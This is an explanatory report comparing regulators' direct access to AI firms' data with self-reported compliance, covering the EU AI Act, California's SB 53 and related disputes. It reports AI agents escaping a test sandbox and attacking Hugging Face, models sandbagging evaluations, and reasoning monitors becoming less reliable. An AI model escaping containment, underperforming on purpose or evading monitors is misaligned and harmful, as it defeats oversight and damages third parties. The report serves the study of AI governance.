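# Direct regulator access to AI firms' data compared with self-reported compliance

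## How does a regulator learn what a firm is doing?

Public authorities regulate banks, betting companies, factories and, increasingly, companies that build and sell artificial intelligence (AI). Most of what an authority needs to know about these firms is stored on the firms' own computers, such as records of loans and bets, emissions readings and the text of chatbot conversations. The authority can get this information through self-reports or direct access. A *self-report* is information about compliance that the firm selects, prepares and sends to the authority. With *direct access*, the authority takes data from the firm's systems, or from a data store that those systems feed, without waiting for the firm to write a report.

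Regulators usually learn what a firm is doing from the firm's own reports, even in banking, where they have had decades to develop alternatives. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, says in *Future banking data* (2026) that it collects data from them on more than 400 templates. Banks upload the templates to two web portals or email them as spreadsheets. Monthly templates are due 7 to 35 business days after the reporting period ends.

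AI developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds logs of users' conversations and the companies' own incident reports to the list. A product on the market produces some outside evidence, such as user complaints and researchers' tests. But if a company uses a model only in-house, regulators cannot independently find out that it exists, which *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) treats as a different kind of problem.

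The information may also be split between companies. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses the system in its own activity. A bank that runs its customer chat on another company's model is a deployer, and the bank and the provider each hold records the other lacks.

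### The reporting chain

*From data reporting to data-sharing* (Crisanto, Kienecker and colleagues, 2020) describes four steps that financial firms share when producing a regulatory figure. The firm collects *operational data*, the records its business generates anyway, such as the details of each mortgage. It maps these onto *input data*, the elements a report needs, such as the amount outstanding or the number of days a payment is late. It transforms the input data into the required figures, following the authority's instructions. Finally, it transmits the result.

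The chain applies equally to AI. For example, a rule might require a company to report every quarter how many harmful answers its chatbot gave. In one quarter, the chatbot might give 100 million answers, of which 10,000 are harmful on any reasonable reading.

The operational data here are *logs*, time-stamped records of events in a system. A tenth of the traffic comes from business customers whose contracts forbid the company to store conversations. If harmful answers are as common in that traffic as elsewhere, the logs contain 9,000 of them, and nobody further down the chain can recover the other 1,000. Omissions at this step can be larger and less innocent, such as a whole product that nobody connected to the logging system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call the difficulty of confirming that nothing material is missing the "completeness problem". They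 regard it as the core problem of verification when an auditor needs a high level of assurance.

To get input data, the company has to turn text into labels. It runs a classifier, a program that scores each answer for harm, and human reviewers check the answers that score above a threshold. The classifier misses one harmful answer in five, so it catches 7,200. Some of the loss comes from plain error and the rest from judgements made in choosing the threshold and writing the reviewers' guidelines. Harm can't be calculated with a formula, the way a bank calculates how many days late a payment is by subtracting one date from another.

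The company next transforms its count of 7,200 harmful answers into the number of "incidents" that the instructions ask for. It takes an incident to be a conversation, not an answer. Affected conversations contain two harmful answers on average, so 7,200 becomes 3,600. The company then leaves out a third of these as minor, leaving 2,400. The Bank of England's *Transforming data collection from the UK financial sector* (2020) describes how such interpretations accumulate as the authority turns an objective into rules and then instructions, the firm writes its own more detailed version, and programmers turn that into code. Longer instructions only partly solve this, because an authority that specifies too much may ask for data that firms do not have or exclude data that it would have wanted. Crisanto and colleagues add that the transformation usually takes expert judgement from several parts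 of a firm, so two firms can treat the same data differently. A rival with identical logs that counts single answers and keeps the minor ones would report 7,200, three times as many for the same conduct.

Transmission is the easiest step to fix. Someone may attach last quarter's file, or enter a figure in units when the form is in thousands. Automatic validation catches many of these errors, but it would accept 2,400 entered in place of 2.4 because both are valid numbers.

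The authority reads 2,400 when the true number is 10,000, even though nobody has lied. How much direct access could help depends on the stage at which the authority takes the data. If it took the finished figure from the company's server, it would get the same 2,400 some days sooner. With the reviewers' labels, it could do its own count and reach 7,200. If it had the logged conversations, it could apply its own test of harm and get closer to 9,000, but it would still miss the 1,000 that were never logged.

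### From written reports to live feeds

A regulator can learn what a firm is doing in many ways, ranging from a letter from the firm to a live connection to its servers. The table runs roughly from least to most direct, and the ages shown are typical but can vary.

| Arrangement | Who selects the data | Who transforms it | Who can alter it before the authority reads it | Age when read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
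| Narrative report | Firm | Firm | Firm | Weeks to a year |
| Standard form | Authority sets the fields; firm finds the data | Firm | Firm | Weeks to months |
| Granular push | Authority sets the fields; firm extracts the records | Firm labels; authority adds up | Firm, before sending | Minutes to weeks |
| Audited report | Firm; auditor chooses what to check | Firm; auditor recalculates parts | Firm, at more risk of discovery | Months |
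| Records on request | Authority names them; firm searches | Mostly the authority | Firm, before handing over | Days to weeks after the request |
| Inspection | Authority, on site | Authority | Firm, before the visit | Current that day, then stale |
| Data vault | Authority lists the events; firm's software captures them | Firm at capture; authority afterwards | Firm, until the record is sealed | Minutes to days |
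| Pull | Authority, from what the firm makes available | Firm prepares; authority calculates | Firm, until extraction | Hours to a month |
| Live telemetry | Authority and firm agree on signals in advance | Software, automatically | Whoever controls the sending software, normally the firm | Seconds to minutes |

*Granular* data are records of single events, such as one loan, one bet or one model response, rather than totals. Online platforms already submit such records under the EU's Digital Services Act. They send statements of reasons for their content moderation decisions to a European Commission database almost in real time, and they fill in every field themselves. The Commission counted 3.8 billion statements in one 180-day period, or about 21 million a day.

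The order in the middle of the table is open to dispute. An audited annual report is much less current than a granular feed, but it may be harder for a firm to falsify because an outsider has checked part of it against the underlying records. Authorities also combine methods. The PRA can demand information beyond its standard forms under section 165 of Britain's main financial services statute, though it often just asks for it. In a crisis it uses the reports that banks' managers already rely on, which are available quickly, and accepts that figures from different banks will be harder to compare. Inspections can also be disrupted, as in 2020, when the pandemic kept supervisors out of banks' offices and they had to rely on the data that banks sent in.

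A *data vault* is a sealed store, at or near the firm, that records events as they happen and can be read by the regulator. France requires online gambling operators to have one. *Telemetry* is data that a system automatically sends out about its own operation.

In a *push* model, the firm sends data to the authority, and in a *pull* model, the authority extracts it, often through an *application programming interface* (API), a defined way for one computer system to query another. The terms describe who starts the transfer, regardless of how raw or fresh the data are. The EU's moderation database uses push and is granular and nearly live, while a pull system might give an authority only monthly totals. Telemetry is technically a push, but it belongs at the direct-access end of the spectrum because no employee chooses what to send in each message.

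Authorities do not move steadily towards the bottom of the table either. The Bank of England explored pulling data from banks in its 2020 paper. Six years later the PRA proposed incremental reforms, with no fundamental change to its submission platforms. The Building Societies Association (2026) said in its response that the earlier paper was in some respects more ambitious.

### Documents, queries and records of use

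Writers on AI oversight use "access" to mean at least three things: reading documents about a system, sending it queries, and reading records of its real use. Brundage and colleagues list these separately among the things a company can open to an auditor.

In the chatbot case, documents would explain how the company's classifier works and what error rate the company measured. However confidential or detailed, they are self-reports. With querying, the authority sends, say, 5,000 prompts of its own and reads the answers. The advantage is that the company does not write this evidence, but it covers only the model under test on the day of the test. It cannot show how many users received a harmful answer last March. Outsiders often observe behaviour in real use that may not emerge in controlled testing, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). The model may also have changed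 since March. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) warn in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that a provider's silent updates make past behaviour hard to reproduce. Logs do show what happened in March, though they reveal little about prompts that nobody has tried yet. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) summarises Article 92 of the EU's AI Act as allowing authorities to evaluate *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many tasks and fit into many systems, through APIs and, if necessary, source code. On its face, that is a power to query and examine a model, not to read its users' conversations.

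Auditors also classify access by how much of a model someone can see. With *black-box* access they can only send inputs and read outputs. With *white-box* access they can also inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and its intermediate computations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) adds *outside-the-box* access to code, documentation, data and internal evaluation results. An auditor with access to all the weights may still not have seen any real conversations. Definitions of *grey-box* access differ. Brundage and colleagues use the term for a partial view of the model's internals, which can include a sample of logs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for the access a typical deployer has, which includes logs, prompts and records of the system's actions but no weights.

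Dehghantanha and Homayoun also imagine an incident in which a financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant that talks to clients and can carry out transactions. Over several weeks the assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction. The advice firm can compare logs and prompts and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot look inside the model. The provider can test whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. The regulator arrives afterwards, sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause, with the least confidence of the three. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define each position by the material an investigator can obtain, so a regulator with the advice firm's logs would be in the same position as the firm.

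Even complete logs would not record everything an authority wants to know about a system in use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) distinguishes information about where companies have built a model into their products, how people use those products, and what effects this has on people and society. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division. Logs provide good information about use but can miss effects. If someone follows a chatbot's bad medical advice and falls ill, the log shows only an ordinary conversation, and the authority will learn of the illness from a complaint or a doctor, if at all.

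### How direct is "direct"?

Regulators usually still rely on the firm when they pull data directly. Rwanda's central bank pulls data from more than 600 financial institutions, but from separate databases that the institutions fill with their own scripts. When the Bank of England considered a pull system, it envisaged an API that could limit which data the authority saw and set a minimum level of aggregation. It thought it unlikely that it would ever be able to run its own code directly on firms' systems. Firms would also remain responsible for the data being correct, though continuously changing data are harder for a director to sign off than a quarterly return. For accounts and capital figures, the Bank expected firms to keep submitting formally signed-off numbers.

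An authority that collects rawer data has to make the judgements that the firm would otherwise make. Crisanto and colleagues note that some required figures cannot come from granular records alone, because they depend on forecasts or on standards that somebody has to interpret. A count of harmful answers is one such figure. An authority that took all the logged conversations would have to decide for itself what harm means, apply that decision to about 90 million answers, and keep the conversations secure.

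McNulty, Miglionico and Milne (2023), in *Data Access Technologies and the ‘New Governance’ Techniques of Financial Regulation*, want regulators to make use of the firm's involvement by agreeing with it on measures that its managers can observe and the regulator can verify. They argue that older supervision treats the firm as a black box and watches it from outside, while rules that leave firms wide discretion invite "cosmetic" compliance. Their proposal has some merit, since managers who rely on a measure to run the firm have a reason to keep it accurate. They concede that it would require far more dialogue between regulators and firms than is usual now.

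Knowing at which step in the chain the authority takes the data, and who wrote and maintains the software that brings the data to that point, is more informative than knowing that access is "direct". Suppose the authority has a live connection to the chatbot company's table of flagged answers. An engineer raises the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms for the reviewers, and the number of flagged answers halves. The authority sees the fall within minutes, but unless the data includes the threshold, the authority cannot tell that the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

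## What do AI firms report about themselves, and how complete is it?

Under the main AI reporting laws, companies file descriptions of how they manage risk, summaries of their tests, and reports of individual accidents that are severe enough, rather than counts like the chatbot company's 2,400 incidents. They have even more discretion than banks, because they often decide for themselves whether they have anything to file.

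### Who files what

Some of the duties below apply to providers of systems that the EU's AI Act calls *high-risk*, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. The rest apply to developers of the largest general-purpose models, which American states call *frontier models*. California sets the threshold for these models at 10^26 computing operations in training, and its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

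| Filing | Who files | When | Recipient | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model report, EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | By the time the model goes on the EU market; every six months for top models | AI Office | AI Office; often outside evaluators |
| Serious incident report, EU Code of Practice | The same signatories | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | AI Office |
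| Monitoring plan, AI Act Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Nobody routinely; authorities can ask for it | The authority that asks |
| Serious incident report, AI Act Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Same start; within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the widest harms | Authority where the incident happened | That authority |
| Safety framework and transparency reports, California | Large developers; smaller ones file a shorter transparency report | Framework reviewed yearly; transparency report with each new model | The public | Nobody routinely |
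| Summary of risks from in-house use, California | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set | Office of Emergency Services | Nobody independent |
| Critical safety incident report, California | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority in urgent cases | Office of Emergency Services |
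| Similar set, New York | Large developers | From January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Nobody independent |

The EU's model reports are the fullest of these documents. Providers that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, describe the model, the risks they looked for, their test results and their safeguards, and explain why they think the remaining risk is acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, normally gets the report unredacted, while the public gets a summary at most. Providers still control much of the content. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Code specifies the stages at which providers must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant. They also decide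 which changes to a model are "material" enough to require a new assessment, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying obligations only since 2 August 2026, and it can demand more documents if a report seems to lack detail.

Providers of high-risk systems do not have to file anything yet. Their duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. With some exceptions, the Omnibus also sends reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities when one corporate group develops both the system and the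 general-purpose model underneath it.

Once the duties start, a provider must collect and analyse data on its system's performance for as long as the system is in use, following a plan that it writes itself. The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus replaced a compulsory template for these plans with guidance, which would make them harder to compare. Article 72 does not require the provider to send its findings to anyone. The provider must report only under Article 73, after a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. It also has to learn of the harm before it can report it. A job applicant whom a ranking tool unfairly marks down will probably never know, so the provider and the authority may not find out either.

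California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, has produced the first real record of what AI firms report about themselves. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, its own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. It sends the state confidential quarterly summaries of risks from in-house use, but not the test data behind them. The law bans materially false or misleading statements. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which the Attorney General enforces, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

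New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows the same pattern but also requires developers to register, so the state will know whose filings to expect. California has no such list. Illinois has enacted a third such law, which also requires an annual independent audit, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). California passed two bills on AI auditors in August 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one (*California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, Moses, 2026).

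### Firms that file nothing

The best evidence on missing filings comes from a narrower law about hiring software. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of it and tell applicants about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

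The 95% of employers with no posted audit may not all be breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, or might be violating the law. Nobody can tell which from its website. Wright and colleagues named their paper after this problem.

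The audits that did appear were also suspiciously good. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in discrimination cases. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects members of different groups, so if it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Most hiring tools may meet the standard, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

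The city, which can investigate employers, also missed most of the potential violations. New York's State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the responsible city department received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Complaints were unlikely to work well because applicants usually learn about a tool from the notice that the employer has failed to post.

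The EU has partly closed this gap for high-risk systems. If a system has a listed use but its provider thinks it poses no significant risk, the provider must still enter it in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the provider's written assessment. The Omnibus shortens these entries but keeps the duty to register. Authorities will be able to see which providers have claimed an exemption, but not which have ignored the law.

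Incident reports in California have a similar but more serious problem. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not have to report this under SB 53, the state's AI law, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Most of the law's definition of a "critical safety incident" depends on death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage.

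One part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured. But it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour, and OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills with the safety filters switched off. It is arguable whether a hacking test is designed to elicit deception of the developer. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state nevertheless judged that the incident did not meet the threshold.

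OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but only after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it. OpenAI took days to connect the intrusion with its own tests. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a company that monitors its models badly can meet every deadline and report very little. KQED also warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI did not mean they had had no such incidents. Within days of the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and none triggered the law either.

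The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will not produce its first anonymised totals until 2027. A low total would be as hard to interpret as the 18 hiring audits. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations from November to widen incident reporting and make independent verification compulsory. The recommendations are not yet law.

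### Filings with gaps

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main model, how they built it and how people use it. In the 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies, which averaged 40, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Much of the information about use is in the companies' logs, so in principle a regulator could get it without waiting for them to publish it.

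Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used only public evidence to score 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on the promise to protect model weights from theft. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that the company kept its promise, so some of these companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

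In both studies the researchers wrote the scoring criteria, so a company can reply that it never agreed to disclose those things. That reply is weaker under SB 53, because the law binds a company to the framework it wrote itself. OpenAI's May 2026 framework commits it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released three models or previews between June and September without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, called this a violation.

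OpenAI had instead assessed the models under an older internal framework, which does not cover loss of control. That assessment put its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, in the highest risk category for cyberattacks. The company says it is confident that it complies with the law and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations. The Midas Project needed only public documents to make its case, because they showed that the tiers were missing. If OpenAI had published the tiers, it would have been much harder for the Midas Project to find out whether they were right.

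A company can also avoid this kind of mismatch by promising less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to a Future of Life Institute assessment that KQED cites. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

An investigation brought to light the largest known gap in AI firms' self-reporting. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and its testing practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports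 that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both figures are right, OpenAI had disclosed roughly a third of them.

The lawsuit rests on unfair competition and public nuisance law. The 27 disclosures do not show that OpenAI broke SB 53, since many of the other incidents may have fallen below the reporting threshold. The figure of 80 is also self-reported. The Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and that it refused to detail every incident it knew about. The true number could be higher, and another investigator might define "losing control" differently.

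### Filings that are false

None of these studies could detect a company that gave plausible but false answers in every field. The transparency index measures what companies disclose, so a false answer could score as well as a true one. The students who looked for hiring audits could read them but had no access to the data behind them. Detecting a false report requires either the underlying records or an employee willing to talk, which is one reason SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

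In the first dispute under SB 53, in February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model with such strong hacking skills. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The dispute was mainly about what the framework's wording meant, so access to OpenAI's servers wouldn't have settled it.

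California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI has said that it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring.

Such a case is hard to prove under SB 53 itself. The ban on misleading statements does not cover those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so the state would need to know what the company's staff knew when they wrote the report. That evidence may no longer exist. LaRoche notes that California, New York and Illinois require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

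### What only the company can report

Self-reports also contain information that logs don't, such as a company's reasons for its decisions. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI tested which dangerous tasks the model could do, the model sometimes refused to try. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI chose to risk overestimating the danger rather than missing it. A regulator with every log of those tests would see the refusals, but would have to guess how OpenAI had interpreted them and why.

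More worryingly, the same report says that OpenAI released Astra despite finding that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A regulator with access to telemetry might see that a monitor was catching less, but would not learn from it that managers knew and accepted this, or what they were relying on instead.

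Logs record only what has already happened, so they also leave out a company's plans. A framework can commit a company to act if a future model turns out to be dangerous, and outsiders can later hold the company to that commitment. The Midas Project could complain about missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had promised them in writing. This is a good reason to require self-reports even when a regulator can read a company's systems directly.

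Supporters of SB 53 also point to developers' expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which developers, who hold much of the relevant technical knowledge, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions" when managing catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. This objection seems right about the current law, because California relies on developers to manage and disclose their own risks, but verification so far depends mostly on watchdogs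 reading public documents and on the Attorney General's subpoenas.

Better reporting rules could make some omissions visible without direct access. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points in a model's life at which developers must make judgement calls, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Every provider would then explain its choice at each point. A provider could still give a poor or dishonest explanation, but the AI Office would see if one was missing.

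## What can authorities demand to see inside AI firms today?

An authority that doubts a company's filing, or never received one, needs a legal power to look further. The European Union has an unusually detailed set of these powers over AI, most of which took effect only in August 2026. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Power in the AI Act | Who is subject to it | What the authority gets | When it can use it |
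|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information, Article 91 | Providers of general-purpose models | Documents and answers that the provider compiles | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Documentation and datasets, Article 74 | Providers of high-risk systems | Documents and the data used in development | When its tasks require them |
| Logs, Article 21 | Providers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs that the provider controls | On a reasoned request |
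| Source code, Article 74 | Providers of high-risk systems | Source code | After documents and tests have fallen short |
| Model evaluation, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Hands-on access, possibly including weights and servers | When documents are insufficient, or to investigate large-scale risks |
| Inspection, Article 75a | Companies whose AI systems the AI Office supervises | Premises, data, copies of records, staff explanations | When its supervision requires it |

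Authorities are already using their powers over general-purpose models, but their powers over high-risk systems will matter little until December 2027, when the postponed duties of those systems' providers begin.

### Requests for documents

The European Commission's mildest power, currently set out in *Article 91*, is to ask a provider for the documentation it already has to keep, or for any additional information needed to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

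A company's answer to the Commission is still a self-report, although the Commission picks the questions. Suppose the chatbot company from the earlier example also built its own model. The Commission could ask for its reviewers' guidelines and its rule for leaving out minor incidents, if these were relevant to compliance. It would then see why the company reported 2,400 incidents after flagging 7,200 answers, but not the harmful answers that the classifier missed or that nobody logged.

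The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most powerful models received extra questions about their additional duties. In an interview for Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor use of a model after release.

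The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. It chose developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. Providers of general-purpose models have to publish this summary, so a missing one was useful evidence, unlike a missing audit under New York City's hiring law.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had heard from the Commission. The recipients' answers are not publicly known.

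According to Virkkunen, the Commission asked companies how they monitor use. A company could answer that fully by describing its classifier and review team, without sharing what the monitoring found or handing over any flagged conversations.

It is also slightly unclear how binding the Commission's letters were. They were titled "Simple request for information". Elsewhere in EU law, a company may decline a simple request but must not mislead the authority if it replies. Article 91 contains no such exemption, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that refusal alone can lead to a fine. Euractiv, however, reports that the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine a company for not replying.

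An authority also has to know that there is something to ask about. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The AI Office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. The office could use them to learn where to look without waiting for the provider.

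### Evaluating a model from the inside

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office test a general-purpose model itself if the information it got under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most powerful models. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission may then request access to the model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

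That phrase left a lot open to dispute. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, settles much of it. Article 2 requires the Commission to issue a decision listing the technical means, components and conditions of access, with a time limit. The Commission may also set minimum speeds, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests.

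The access can include:

- an API
- source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The list is open-ended, but the access must suit the aims of the evaluation. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede it.

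Levels of access beyond the API let evaluators answer questions they can't answer by prompting the model. An evaluator who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, then test what it can do. Access to the hosting infrastructure could reveal filters that block an answer before the user sees it.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, supported the deeper levels. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 by the testing organisation METR. METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning the model could have deliberately underperformed without METR noticing.

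The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could record what the Commission does with the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, as Uuk points out, the provider could watch the tests and adapt the model's behaviour to them.

This precaution seems reasonable, but it has drawbacks. Companies also use logs to detect when someone is copying their weights, and an evaluator with employee-level access would be an attractive target for thieves. If the provider and the Commission later disagree about what the model did in a test, the provider may have no record of its own. The Regulation does not specify what record the Commission must keep.

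The Commission can also appoint outside experts to do the testing. Under Articles 3 and 4, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources the experts share with AI providers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and maintain security protocols. The Commission can choose them from a standing list or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. A provider can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides.

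Article 5 allows the Commission to use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding. A Commission spokesman said on 11 September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company has a much stronger reason to open its systems if it expects to lose its market than if it expects only a fine.

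Access to usage records during an evaluation is less certain. Some employees of AI companies read flagged conversations, and the servers that host a model may store its logs, so a broad reading of employee-level access would cover both. But Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and an implementing regulation cannot expand the power granted by the Act. A court therefore seems more likely to uphold a narrower reading that excludes these records. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis if it requested them under Article 91 and showed that it needed them to assess compliance.

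*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company uses only in-house may still fall under the AI Act. This matters in practice because, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an internal-only research model played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. If Andrš is right, the Commission could demand access to such a model, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

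### What changed after the draft

The Commission published a draft of the Regulation on 12 March 2026. AI & Partners, a Netherlands-based business association, objected the same day (PPC Land, 2026). The association called employee-level access an inconsistent standard that depends on the provider, and asked instead for "access necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". It also complained that providers could not contest the terms of access before having to comply.

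The first objection has some merit, because a company that lets only a few engineers access its weights might seem to have to give evaluators less access than a careless rival would. The Commission kept the phrase, but the final text treats employee-level access as one possibility among others, so a company cannot limit an evaluation by restricting its own staff. The requirement that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" is close to what the association wanted, though looser.

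The association got little on the second objection. A provider can ask for more time or challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision.

The Commission softened the rule on logging. The draft would have let it require providers to "disable and remove" logging measures, but the final text lets it require only that they "disable" them, so a provider can presumably switch them back on afterwards. The Commission also raised the minimum time for providers to answer preliminary findings against them from 14 days to 21.

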